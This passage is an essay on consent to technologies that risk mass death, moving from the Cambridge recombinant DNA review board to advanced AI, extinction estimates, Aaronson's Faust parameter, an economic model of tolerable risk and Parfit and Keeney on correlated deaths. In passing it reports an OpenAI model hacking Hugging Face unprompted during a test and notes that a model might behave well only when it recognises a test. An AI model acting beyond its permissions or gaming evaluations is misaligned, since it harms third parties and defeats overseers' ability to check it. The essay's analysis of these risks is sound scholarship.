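Rules on outdoor geoengineering research in 2026 differ from place to place. A 2010 decision under the UN biodiversity convention discourages geoengineering but exempts small scientific studies, and the United States has never joined the convention. In 2025 Florida made it a felony to release substances into the air in order to change the weather or the amount of sunlight. The same year, ARIA, a British government research agency, committed about £57 million to research on cooling the climate. Its programme includes small outdoor experiments, which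 can begin only after a published environmental assessment and local consultation. The Israeli-American company Stardust raised $60 million in private funding in 2025 and said it hoped to begin tests in April 2026, with its particles kept inside an aircraft. These projects still have no settled procedure for obtaining the world's consent or for determining whom to ask.

### The Cambridge review board

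Gene researchers had stopped before anyone made them. By 1973 biologists could make recombinant DNA by splicing DNA from one organism into that of another. Many used *E. coli*, a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut, and some feared that a modified strain might escape and spread cancer genes or antibiotic resistance. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, asked scientists everywhere to hold off on the riskiest experiments. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the risk.

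The public had no vote at Asilomar, and Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists were making public policy in private. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the scientists' approach into federal guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of laboratory containment, P1 to P4.

Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory at the time. The mayor of Cambridge, Alfred Vellucci, held televised hearings, and in July the city council asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to suspend P3 work for three months, a period it later extended. The city then appointed a review board of eight residents, none of whom worked with recombinant DNA. Its chair was a former mayor who ran a heating-oil business, and the other members included a nun, a physician, a structural engineer and a professor of urban policy. The board heard scientists on both sides for about four months and staged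 a mock trial in which the two sides could question each other.

In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended letting the research proceed. It wrote that the pursuit of knowledge could not justify putting the public at risk unless informed citizens were willing to accept the risk. It added conditions to the federal guidelines, such as tests on the bacteria for antibiotic resistance, health monitoring for laboratory workers, and a community member on each university's safety committee. The council made the rules law in February and banned P4 experiments from the city.

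The rules made some research harder. In 1978 the Harvard biologist Walter Gilbert had to take his team to Porton Down, a British military research site, to work on the human insulin gene, because the NIH guidelines required P4 containment. But Gilbert's company, Biogen, opened a laboratory in Cambridge in 1982, and the city became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, mostly because of its universities. The law at least did not prevent that growth, and companies may have liked knowing what the rules were.

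### Why one city could say yes

The claim that asking for consent stops all innovation is false if consent means what it meant in Cambridge. The public there asked for a say, got one, and delayed P3 work for about seven months. The city banned P4 experiments but allowed research below that level. If consent means the "full, global consensus" that the Saami Council demanded, which is only slightly weaker than an individual veto, the claim is close to true for any technology that affects the whole world.

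The Cambridge and Swedish cases differ in who had the authority to decide, though two cases cannot show which features of a consent process matter most. Cambridge had an elected council with power over the laboratory, so the argument could end in a decision. In Sweden, Harvard's committee could advise, the space corporation could refuse a customer, and the Saami Council could object, but nobody had clear authority to consent on behalf of the people affected. But authority may not be enough, since Alameda's council had the power to approve a very low-risk experiment and stopped it.

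The review board could also change the proposal. Most of the worried residents feared that something would escape, and better containment made that less likely. The Saami Council objected to the purpose of the research, so adding instruments to the balloon would not have satisfied it. Some people in Cambridge also opposed altering genes on principle. The board's conditions did not address their objection, and they were overruled, as minorities are under collective consent.

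The board also could not consent for anyone outside Cambridge, a city of about 100,000 people. If the worst fears about modified bacteria had been right, an epidemic would have reached neighbouring Somerville within days and other continents soon afterwards. People in those places had no seat on the board, and almost none of them knew it was meeting.

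## The development of advanced AI

The residents on the Cambridge review board could set conditions on a laboratory's work before the work began. No comparable body has ruled on the development of advanced AI, although some of its developers say it could kill everyone.

### What the builders say

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from a vast amount of text. According to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, he wrote that both companies were racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than the cleverest people, and "gambling with our lives". In his view, many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while people at Anthropic had but raced anyway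 because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He also objected to who was making the decision. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes him as saying that this gamble "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", its office messaging system.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), publicly agreed with him. He put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. He later added that the risk from present models was low and that he worried about future systems that improve themselves, according to Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'*.

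A 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year. That annual risk is roughly equal to an American's lifetime risk of dying in a car crash, and about a thousand times the higher of the thresholds Hansson reports.

Other well-known estimates are for different outcomes. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of things going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for human civilisation at 10–25%. Truthdig reports this as a 25% chance that AI kills everyone, but a civilisation can go badly wrong and leave most people alive. Scher and colleagues also cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers estimated the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, assuming somebody builds AI that outperforms people at every task. Of those who replied,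 38% put the chance at 10% or more, and the majority put it below 10%.

In its August risk assessment, Anthropic rated as low the risk that its models would cause a catastrophe through automated research, though it was less confident of this than before. This is compatible with Hubinger's higher estimate, because he was talking about later systems. But it means that most of the danger does not come from releasing a current model. Harvard's balloon raised a similar problem, since a flight without particles could not harm the climate. The link to the larger danger is closer for AI, because several of the companies say their goal is to build machines that surpass people at every mental task.

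### Where the numbers come from

The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, complains that journalists assumed the people who make a technology must know best, and barely asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from. Ball thinks the industry has been allowed to set the terms of the debate and has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand. He argues that the real counter-argument concerns this framing rather than the numbers, and he doesn't offer a lower probability.

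Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, suspected that some of the talk was marketing, since both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Coxon had already denied that it was. A company is unlikely to attract investors by admitting that it has no plan for controlling its product, but a reputation for building something immensely powerful may well raise its share price.

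Ball has good reason to ask where Hubinger's figure came from. Hubinger presented it as a personal belief and published no calculation with it. In that respect, it is more like Compton's three in a million than the limits in the collider reviews, which Kent could check and correct. Knowing how to train a model also doesn't make someone good at forecasting the end of humanity. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, says that more senior employees are generally more worried. They may know more, but people who already feared AI may also have been more likely to join Anthropic early and rise there.

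Nobody has derived a reassuring figure either. CERN's physicists could point to billions of years of cosmic rays, but no superintelligence has ever existed, so there is no comparable safety record. The evidence from current systems is suggestive at most. During a test in July, an OpenAI model hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, on its own. The hack shows that a model can do serious harm its developers did not ask for, but that harm was far less severe than killing everyone.

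### Consent when nobody agrees on the risk

Under an individual veto, any chance of death entitles a person to refuse, so there is no need to estimate how large the risk from AI is. The other tests of consent depend on that estimate, and people disagree about it.

The informed and reasonable person of hypothetical consent would know that the experts disagree, but she could not conclude from this that the risk is zero. Suppose she gives Hubinger's 10% estimate only a one in ten chance of being right and otherwise assumes there is no risk. Her own estimate is then 1% over the decade, or about one in 1,000 a year, which is still a hundred times the higher threshold of one in 100,000 a year. To reach that threshold, she would have to give Hubinger's estimate no more than about a one in a thousand chance of being right.

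Ord and colleagues applied the same reasoning to flaws in safety arguments. Its obvious weakness is that anybody, including the two men who tried from Hawaii to stop the collider, could sway her by naming a large enough number. She therefore needs some reason to take a forecaster seriously, and Ball's complaint is strongest here. But Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI and no longer works for Google, called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable". It would take a great deal of confidence to be 99.9% sure that both men are wrong.

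Häggström thinks developers should have to show convincingly, before they deploy a system, that its risk is small. He doubts that current tests can show this, because no finite set of tests covers every situation a model will encounter after release, and a sufficiently clever model might behave well only when it recognises a test. If he is right, his rule would in effect ban deployment until someone invents better tests. Existing tests do sometimes stop a release, though. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed an internal alignment evaluation, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), a Chinese summary of an interview with Altman.

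Collective consent depends least on an agreed estimate of the risk. Legislatures decide about wars and power stations while experts disagree, and voters can weigh the disagreement for themselves, but they need someone they trust to examine the evidence. Around the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it had not shared its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, with security bodies outside the United States, including Britain's AI Security Institute, which had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

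The dispute does not excuse an executive who privately believes the high figure. Similarly, if A fires a gun at B while B is asleep, believing there is a one in ten chance of killing him, A treats B appallingly even if the gun turns out to be a toy.

### Altman's "bad things"

On 4 October 2026 POLITICO published an interview in which Altman explained how OpenAI differed from Anthropic. He said the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and people's freedom to use it. Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI benefits warrant accepting some risks* lists major hacks, misuse and scams as his examples. He would not restrict the technology to one careful laboratory to prevent all of these, because he expects people to do far more good than harm with it.

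Common Dreams (2026) collected angry replies to Altman's statement. Patrick Gaspard of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called it "freaking insane" and said the companies wanted everyone else to put up with harm for their profits. Josh Marshall, who founded the news site Talking Points Memo, wanted a political movement against it. The pollster Adam Carlson complained that Altman had not said which bad things he meant, which is a little unfair because Altman gave examples.

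Both reports left out a limit that Altman set in the same interview. The Daily Beast's *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation* quotes him saying that he would not "accept really catastrophic risk", such as "a serious loss of control to AI". Digital Trends' *OpenAI CEO says AI will cause some bad things* also reports this limit. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on AI's future* misstates it by writing that Altman "doesn't buy into" catastrophic risks, as if he had denied that they exist.

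With the limit restored, Altman's view of scams and hacks is close to most people's view of cars. These harms fall on particular people who never agreed to them, and a victim who doesn't use AI is much like a pedestrian too poor to drive. Gaspard's point about profits is fair here. But governments can punish the scammers, compensate the victims and tighten the rules after each bad year, as Britain eventually did with its speed limit.

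Altman can accept harms like these without accepting a risk to all of humanity, and he says he doesn't accept such a risk. The charge that requiring consent proves too much assumes that a rule strict enough to forbid a risk to all of humanity must also forbid those other harms. Altman runs one of the companies the consent argument is aimed at, and he himself distinguishes between the two, so he can't answer his critics just by pointing out that cars kill people too. He and Häggström still disagree about whether OpenAI's work poses the kind of risk he rejects, and about who should judge that.

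The line is also vaguer than it sounds. According to Huxiu, Altman's position is that a devastating catastrophe must not happen even once. Everyone can agree that the outcome is unacceptable, but people disagree about how large a *chance* of it is acceptable. If the answer is none, OpenAI could not train a more capable model without being certain that it was safe. In 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and ten months later he co-founded OpenAI. Presumably he is willing to take some chance, but he has not said how large.

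### The Faust parameter

In 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed that each person has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction that he or she would accept from AI, and he put his own at 2%. (In the legend, Faust sells his soul to the devil in exchange for knowledge.) With eight billion people alive, a 2% risk of extinction comes to 160 million expected deaths. Aaronson does not think an extinction risk below 2% is a good enough reason to stop developing AI, because plenty of other things threaten to wipe humanity out and AI might save it from them.

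Häggström doesn't give his own figure, but says it is far below the present risk, which he judges to be in double digits. He warns against using the parameter to approve releases one at a time. If 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable for GPT-6 and GPT-7, and for each new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Suppose each release independently carries a 2% risk of human extinction. Humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases is then 0.98^35, or about 49%. Keeping the total risk to 2% would require each release to carry no more than about 0.058%, or one in 1,700.

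The risks from successive releases may not be independent. They may all depend on a single unknown fact, such as whether today's training methods produce systems that turn on people once they are capable enough. In that case the releases largely share one risk, and the total might stay close to 2%. But later models will be more capable, and each could carry a higher risk than the last. Häggström's warning is sound advice for a company or regulator that looks at one model at a time. It is not really an objection to Aaronson, whose 2% covers AI development as a whole.

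Aaronson's proposal has a different problem as a guide to consent. He leaves the parameter to individual judgement, but someone who would accept a 2% risk and someone who would accept a one-in-a-million risk have to live with the same AI systems.

### How much risk an economist would tolerate

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, try to calculate an acceptable probability of human extinction from AI. They imagine a benevolent planner who chooses between two futures on humanity's behalf. Without transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people, consumption grows by 1.75% a year. With it, consumption might grow by 30% a year, but the AI kills everyone at once with probability *p*.

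The planner adds up human welfare in each future, discounting later years at 3% a year and counting extinction as zero. Call the total W₀ without the AI and W₁ with an AI that behaves well. The planner is indifferent between the two futures when

(1 − p) × W₁ = W₀

so the highest tolerable risk is 1 − W₀/W₁.

The result depends mostly on risk aversion, θ, which in this model measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If θ is 1 or less, welfare can rise without limit, and a large enough fortune can make up for a large risk of death. If θ is above 1, welfare has a ceiling, and people already near it have little to gain from getting richer but would lose everything if they died. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1, because most studies of individual behavior find them.

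| Risk aversion (θ) | Highest tolerable risk in Growiec and Prettner | Same formula, with today's consumption at 50 times subsistence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 1% |

(Their text gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but their table and the formula both give 0.28%.) At a θ of 0.7, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction.

The near-zero figures also depend on how close people already are to the greatest possible welfare. Judging from the published results, the model seems to set today's consumption at about 47,000 times the minimum needed to survive. At a θ of 1.5, people already enjoy 99.5% of the greatest possible welfare, so growth can add almost nothing. A ratio of 50 seems more realistic, and the last column of the table uses it. The tolerable risk still falls steeply as θ rises, but no longer to nearly zero. In either column,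 Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is low enough for the planner whose θ is 1 but too high for the two more cautious planners.

The planner is a mathematical version of hypothetical consent, and Hansson's doubt about such consent applies to it because its answer depends on a value of θ that nobody has agreed to. Growiec and Prettner expect the real decision to fall to a few political leaders and chief executives, whose careers suggest an unusually low aversion to existential risk.

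### What the public has agreed to

Huxiu reports that ChatGPT now has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, about 15% of the world's population. Even if Samuel were wrong and using a chatbot did amount to agreeing to the risk, most people would not have agreed to it.

In 2016 Altman told The New Yorker that OpenAI was planning a way for "wide swaths of the world" to elect representatives to a governance board. He said that if he weren't involved, he would wonder why the people at OpenAI got to decide what happened to him. Truthdig points out that OpenAI never held such an election.

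Polls show unease about AI, but the results depend on what people are asked. Truthdig cites a 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which half of American adults said "the increased use of AI in daily life" made them more concerned than excited. Only 10% were more excited than concerned. Truthdig infers that the public would probably vote to end the development of advanced AI. The survey doesn't support that inference, because Pew asked only how people felt about AI in daily life. People who fear for their jobs and people who fear extinction would give the same answer, without saying whether anyone should build a superintelligence.

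A survey published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, came closer. About 64% of the American adults surveyed said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. That figure includes both people who would consent on that condition and people who refuse outright.

The institute published that survey alongside a public statement on superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed. They called for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree that it can be kept safe and under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The second condition is a demand for collective consent, which would apply even if every expert considered superintelligence safe. The statement does not specify how to measure buy-in, or in which countries. It is also a petition rather than a vote,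 though its supporters range from Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, to Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

Some legislators have proposed banning superintelligence. Miotti writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the British MP Alex Sobel introduced the world's first bill to do so on 8 September 2026, the day Coxon resigned. The bill would ban superintelligence in Britain and require the government to press for an international ban. Miotti runs ControlAI, the group behind the bill, so he has an interest in making it look important. Within three days, more than 70 members of Parliament from several parties had urged the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to adopt it. In mid-September it was still before Parliament, where few bills become law without the government's support. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and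 Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban superintelligence and work towards an international ban, but it had not become law either.

President Trump has so far largely dismissed calls for new restrictions on AI, on the grounds that they would make it harder to compete with China. Americans elected him, but that is only weak support for any claim that the United States has consented to the risk by not stopping the companies. AI risk was hardly central to the 2024 campaign, and people in other countries had no vote.

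### The cost of waiting

Delaying advanced AI could do harm that critics of AI often overlook. About 60 million people die each year, many of them from diseases that better AI might help to cure. A patient who dies during a moratorium did not consent to it. A legal ban also goes beyond failing to help her, because it stops other people from making something that might have saved her life. The conflict is the same as in Jacobson's case, since one person's veto over the risk would override another person's veto over the delay.

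If a well-behaved superintelligence would prevent one death in ten, each year of delay would mean roughly 6 million more deaths, equal to the expected deaths from a 0.075% risk of extinction. A year's delay would still save lives on balance if developers used it to lower the risk of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. If AI would prevent every death, which is the most anyone could hope for, that threshold would rise to 0.75 percentage points.

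For somebody who accepts Hubinger's estimate, this is an easy test to pass. A year of safety research that cut a 10% risk to 9% would be worth more than all the deaths in the world that year. For somebody who thinks the whole risk is one in 10,000, no delay could be worth 6 million lives. The reply about delay is therefore only as strong as the case for a low probability. (It also needs the cures to be real. The economist Charles Jones has found that a planner would tolerate much more risk if AI lengthened lives as well as making people richer, since extra years don't lose their value as quickly as extra money.)

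The total also hides a conflict between people. An 85-year-old with cancer might reasonably want advanced AI developed quickly, while a healthy child's parents might reasonably want to wait. No policy gives both the patient and the child their best prospects, so Frick's answer for vaccines does not apply here.

A halt to advanced AI development need not end all AI research or use. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would prohibit the largest training runs and some research but leave people free to use existing AI. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for such a halt, and they concede that it would mean giving up some of AI's benefits.

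### If one company stopped

The other strong reply is that one company's restraint may not make anybody safer. Coxon says people at Anthropic think this way, and Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race because the race would happen without him. Scher and colleagues agree with the premise, and estimate that if the United States paused on its own, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

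The reply works only if the company's participation lowers the overall risk. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% with a careful company in the lead and 15% without it. Then the company lowers everyone's risk by staying in the race, and people would have reason to want it there. But an extra competitor may also make the others hurry. If the risk would have been 8% without the company, it makes everyone worse off by taking part. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, and each company has a strong financial motive to believe the first.

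The reply works less well for the companies as a group. Each can say that the danger would exist without it, but together they create all of it. Governments made a similar argument about carbon emissions, and the International Court of Justice rejected it. The comparison isn't exact, because every tonne of carbon dioxide adds to warming, while a careful AI company might reduce the total risk. But a company that races only because its rivals do has no reason to oppose a rule that would stop them all.

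Scher and colleagues draw that conclusion and call for a global agreement led by the United States and China, with inspectors to check how each side uses its AI chips. The companies have taken smaller steps. In September Amodei urged the industry to slow down, and Altman publicly endorsed the idea. Later that month several companies signed an agreement at the White House to police themselves. The agreement is voluntary, so a company that keeps to it still has to worry that its rivals will not.

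## What separates extinction risk from spread-out risk

Suppose each of the world's eight billion people faces a 1% risk of death, about the same as an American's lifetime risk of dying in a car crash. If the risks are independent, about 80 million people will die, give or take about 9,000. If the risks are fully correlated, there is a 99% chance that nobody dies and a 1% chance that everyone does.

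The expected number of deaths is 80 million in both cases, and each person's risk is 1%. Anyone who judges a risk only by the danger to each individual therefore has to treat the two alike. This includes people who set a threshold for each person's risk and ex ante contractualists such as Frick, who look only at each person's prospects.

Judging the risks ex post, by the harm that actually results, doesn't help a critic of AI either. If the risks are independent, it is practically certain that millions of people will die and have a very strong complaint, whereas if they are correlated, there is a 99% chance that nobody will have any complaint. An ex post contractualist who takes account of these odds may well find the spread-out risk harder to justify than the risk of extinction.

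*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) models someone who has a yearly chance *m* of dying alone and a yearly chance *M* of dying along with the rest of humanity. If he cares only about himself, he has no reason to distinguish between the two risks, because both shorten his life in the same way. If he also cares about his descendants, and births in the family make up for deaths, only *M* matters, because his family can continue after his death unless humanity goes extinct.

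### Who would be left

People often react more strongly when many deaths happen together. When a train accident at Kaprun killed 155 people, Austria held two days of national mourning. In *Catastrophic Risk*, the philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson points out that 552 people died on Austrian roads in 2010 and that few would call that a catastrophe.

Sometimes there is a good reason for this reaction. Stefánsson imagines a remote village that has only two doctors, Ann and Bob, and would struggle to attract new ones. One doctor's death would be a tragedy, but the death of both would be a catastrophe for the village because nobody would be left to treat the patients.

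In other cases people have good reason to prefer correlated risks. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) contrasts two examples. In the first, the American president and vice president do not fly together, so that one crash can't kill both. In the second, which the economist Thomas Schelling considered in 1968, a family of four must fly and know that one of four aircraft is defective, but not which one. Each has a one in four chance of dying whether they travel together or separately. If they take four planes, one of them will certainly die and the other three will grieve. If they take the same plane, they will probably all live, and if they don't, none of them will be left to grieve.

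One point in favour of the correlated gamble is that extinction would leave nobody bereaved. In the spread-out case, a person with 150 relatives, friends and colleagues would have a 78% chance of losing at least one of them. Extinction would also leave no patients without a doctor and no country without a president. A critic who thinks the correlated gamble is worse than 80 million scattered deaths can't just extend the example of the village, because the extra harm in the village falls on survivors.

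### Compensation, correction and accountability

After 80 million independent deaths, the survivors could compensate the victims' families. At $250,000 per death, the limit in the American vaccine programme, this would cost $20 trillion, or about $2,500 per survivor. The money would not help the dead, so this difference from extinction matters more to their families than to them.

A company that risks killing everyone could pay people only in advance, for bearing the risk. The amount depends heavily on the value placed on a life. Matthew Rendall reports that in 2004 the American judge Richard Posner put the cost of human extinction "very conservatively" at $600 trillion. On that estimate, the company would owe $6 trillion for a 1% risk, or $750 a person. American regulators typically value preventing a death at more than $10 million, which would make the payment over $100,000 a person. The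 total would be several times what the world produces in a year. No AI company could afford that, but it would owe the same sum in advance for the independent risks.

A spread-out risk is also much easier to measure. In the worked example, people could estimate the true risk almost exactly by counting the deaths. If the deaths came evenly over ten years, about 8 million people would die in the first year, and a government that then banned the activity would save the other 72 million. People would learn very little from surviving the correlated gamble. They had a 99% chance of surviving if the risk was 1% and a 90% chance if it was 10%, so their survival favours the lower figure by only 1.1 to one.

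People may still get warnings from smaller failures, such as the false alarm that Petrov dealt with in 1983 or the OpenAI model that hacked Hugging Face. These warnings are useful if the danger grows gradually, but people have to guess how close each incident came to disaster.

Courts and elections make companies more careful partly by threatening to punish them afterwards. A company that killed 80 million people could expect prosecutions and angry voters. If it risks human extinction instead, it will probably avoid disaster and keep its profits. But if everyone dies, no court will be left to punish it, so people have to hold it to account before it takes the risk.

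An AI company's executives would also die in an extinction, which gives them some reason for caution. But the taxi driver in Häggström's example was willing to jump the gap even though he would die too if the jump failed. Growiec and Prettner find that awareness of the danger can weaken people's motive to prevent it. People who think extinction is more likely expect less of a future to enjoy, so they become more impatient and less willing to sacrifice now to make the future safer.

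Exit and reciprocity do not depend on whether risks are correlated. Nobody in the worked example can escape either risk. In practice, people can sometimes avoid a spread-out risk by refusing a vaccine or taking another street, but nobody can move away from a risk to the whole planet. The executives face the risk too, but that doesn't make it reciprocal, because most of the people they endanger do nothing that could kill the executives.

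### Parfit's comparison and Finneron-Burns's reply

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He says most people think the greater difference is between peace and the first war, but he believes the difference between the two wars is very much greater.

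With today's population, a war that killed 99% of people would kill 7.92 billion, and a war that killed everyone would kill only 80 million more. Parfit thinks those last 80 million deaths would make the greater difference, because of what the survivors could have gone on to do. Civilisation began a few thousand years ago, and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, so nearly all of human history may still be to come. He expects classical utilitarians to agree because they would regret the loss of all the happiness that future people could have had. He also expects agreement from people who see little value in a mere sum of happiness, because they would regret the loss of future science, art and moral progress.

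*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* assumes, for illustration, that without extinction 10 billion people would live on Earth at any time for another 1.6 million years. Extinction would then mean the loss of 1.6 × 10¹⁶ years of life, and a 1% chance of it would mean an average loss of 1.6 × 10¹⁴ years. If the 80 million victims of the spread-out risk each lost 40 years, the total would be 3.2 × 10⁹ years. On these assumptions, the 1% chance of extinction is about 50,000 times worse, provided the survivors of the spread-out risk soon restored the population.

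Häggström cites a conservative estimate by Bostrom of 10¹⁶ future people. With that many lives at stake, a one in a million risk of extinction amounts to 10 billion expected deaths, which can overwhelm every other consideration. Häggström has some sympathy for this way of thinking but considers it an impractical detour when the danger may come within a few years and would kill people who are alive now. Others fear that governments could use such high stakes to justify pre-emptive war or authoritarian rule, according to *Extinction of the human species*.

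Most people do not seem to share Parfit's ranking. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* tested five variations of his comparison on 1,251 members of the British public. One group compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Fewer than a quarter of that group thought the difference between the last two was greater than the difference between the first two, The Psychologist reports. Some people don't think extinction would be bad. In surveys reported in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, 66% to 70% of American and Chinese respondents said that extinction within a century would be bad, 6% to 10% said it would be good, and the rest thought it would be neither.

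Elizabeth Finneron-Burns (2015), in *What We Owe to Future People*, disputes Parfit's reason from within Scanlon's contractualism, which asks whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle permitting an act. She considers four reasons for rejecting one that permits human extinction:

- Billions of happy people would never be born.
- The world would lose its only known form of intelligent life, along with civilisation.
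- People alive at the time could suffer pain or an early death.
- They could also suffer psychologically, for example by losing hope or seeing their life's work become pointless.

Finneron-Burns accepts only the last two. People who will never exist cannot be wronged, so nobody owes them a justification. The loss of civilisation is impersonal, and contractualists do not let anyone reject a principle on impersonal grounds alone. She also doubts that it would be a loss if nobody were left to regret it.

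She concludes that causing extinction is nearly always wrong because of what it does to the living. If everyone freely chose a painless sterilisation and nobody was harmed, she thinks humanity could permissibly die out. But secretly sterilising everybody would be wrong even if it were painless, because people have a claim to decide what happens to their bodies.

*On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2019) objects that nothing in contractualism itself prevents possible people from having a claim to exist. Finneron-Burns has a good answer in *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017). Every combination of egg and sperm is a possible person, so if failing to create one wronged somebody, everyone would be acting wrongly all the time. This answer does not count against Parfit's view that the future would be valuable even though nobody has a claim to live in it. Finneron-Burns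 allows that extinction may be bad in that way without wronging anyone.

The consent argument needs a difference between extinction and scattered deaths that depends on consent, and neither Parfit nor Finneron-Burns fully provides one. Parfit identifies an enormous difference, but it has little to do with consent. If all eight billion people agreed to a 1% risk of extinction, the future would be in just as much danger. Finneron-Burns bases the wrong of extinction on the complaints of living people, who can give or refuse consent. But then each person's complaint about being killed is much the same whether an AI system or a car kills them. The remaining difference is the distress of people who know that humanity is about to end, which they wouldn't feel if the end came without warning.

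### Keeney's result

Sharing a risk equally can seem fairer than imposing it on a few people. In *Equity and Public Risk*, Ralph Keeney (1980) showed that anyone who prefers equal risks must also prefer the gamble in which people live or die together, if only the number of deaths matters and the expected number stays the same.

Two people are enough to show why. Suppose that under one policy Ann is certain to die and Bob is safe, while under another each has an independent 50% risk. Both policies have one expected death. Someone who wants the risks to be equal will choose the second, which has a 25% chance of no deaths, a 50% chance of one and a 25% chance of two. If *u(n)* is the value of an outcome with *n* deaths, this choice means that

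¼*u*(0) + ½*u*(1) + ¼*u*(2) > *u*(1)

Subtracting ½*u*(1) from both sides and doubling what is left gives

½*u*(0) + ½*u*(2) > *u*(1)

The same person must therefore prefer a coin toss that kills both or neither to one certain death. If this holds for larger numbers, they must also prefer a 1% chance of extinction to 80 million scattered deaths. Keeney called the opposite preference catastrophe aversion and showed that it conflicts with the preference for equal risks.

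The weak point is the assumption that only the number of deaths matters. Under a third policy, a coin toss decides whether Ann or Bob dies. Exactly one person still dies, so the assumption gives this policy the same value as condemning Ann, *u*(1). But anyone who cares about equal risks would prefer the coin toss, because it gives each person a 50% chance of dying. Once their risks are equal, fairness gives no further reason to let them die together. Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, later treated the fairness of the chances and the fairness of the deaths as separate considerations, alongside the number of lives lost.

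In the worked example, everyone has a 1% risk in both cases, so a preference for equal *risks* favours neither. A preference for equal *outcomes* favours the correlated gamble, since either everyone lives or everyone dies, but it would be strange to count that equality in favour of extinction. There may also be no single idea of fairness to apply. In *Equity Axioms for Public Risks*, Fishburn (1984) examined six principles of fairness for a society of two and found that they are not all compatible.

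Keeney's proof also assumed independent risks. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017) drop that assumption in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*. In their example, one person has a 50% risk of death and the other a 25% risk, independently, so the chance that both die is 12.5%. A policy that gives each of them a 37.5% risk could leave that chance unchanged, raise it to 37.5% or reduce it to zero, depending on how the policy links the two risks. A government can therefore make risks more equal and a joint disaster less likely at the same time.

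Surveys have not settled whether people prefer to avoid catastrophic risks. Hammerton and colleagues (1982), in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, asked people to compare one certain death among *N* people with an independent risk of 1/*N* for each of them. In a large group, the independent risks have about a 37% chance of killing nobody and a 26% chance of killing two or more. Most respondents were averse to catastrophe. But of the 19 survey results that Rheinberger and Treich list, 13 show people accepting the more catastrophic gamble, three show them avoiding it, and three are mixed.

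Most of these surveys involved fewer than a thousand deaths, and the wording could reverse the answers. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people chose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. 72% chose the certain result when the question described how many would live, but 78% chose to gamble on saving everyone when it described how many would die.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that such answers are a good guide to policy. He compares a one in a million chance that 200 million Americans die with the certain deaths of 200. The expected number of deaths is the same, but he would address the risk to 200 million first, because he thinks losing two-thirds of the country would be more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people. He worries that people neglect dangers that are unlikely but enormous.

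Keeney's comparison is hard to apply to AI because it requires known probabilities and equal expected deaths on both sides. Stefánsson writes that experts who estimate the chance of extinction from AI would readily accept they are only guessing.

### The eight cases compared

The table compares AI with the other technologies. For Trinity, colliders, geoengineering, gene research and AI, it describes the feared disaster and leaves out smaller harms.

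| Case | Size of risk to each person | Correlation | Exit | Reciprocity | Compensation | Correction | Authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Under 1 in 1 million a year (US today) | Low | Hard for passers-by | Among users | Possible | Quick: officials cut down wires | City permits and safety codes |
| Automobiles | About 1 in 8,000 a year (US) | Low | Hard for pedestrians | Among drivers | Damages | Took years | Legislatures |
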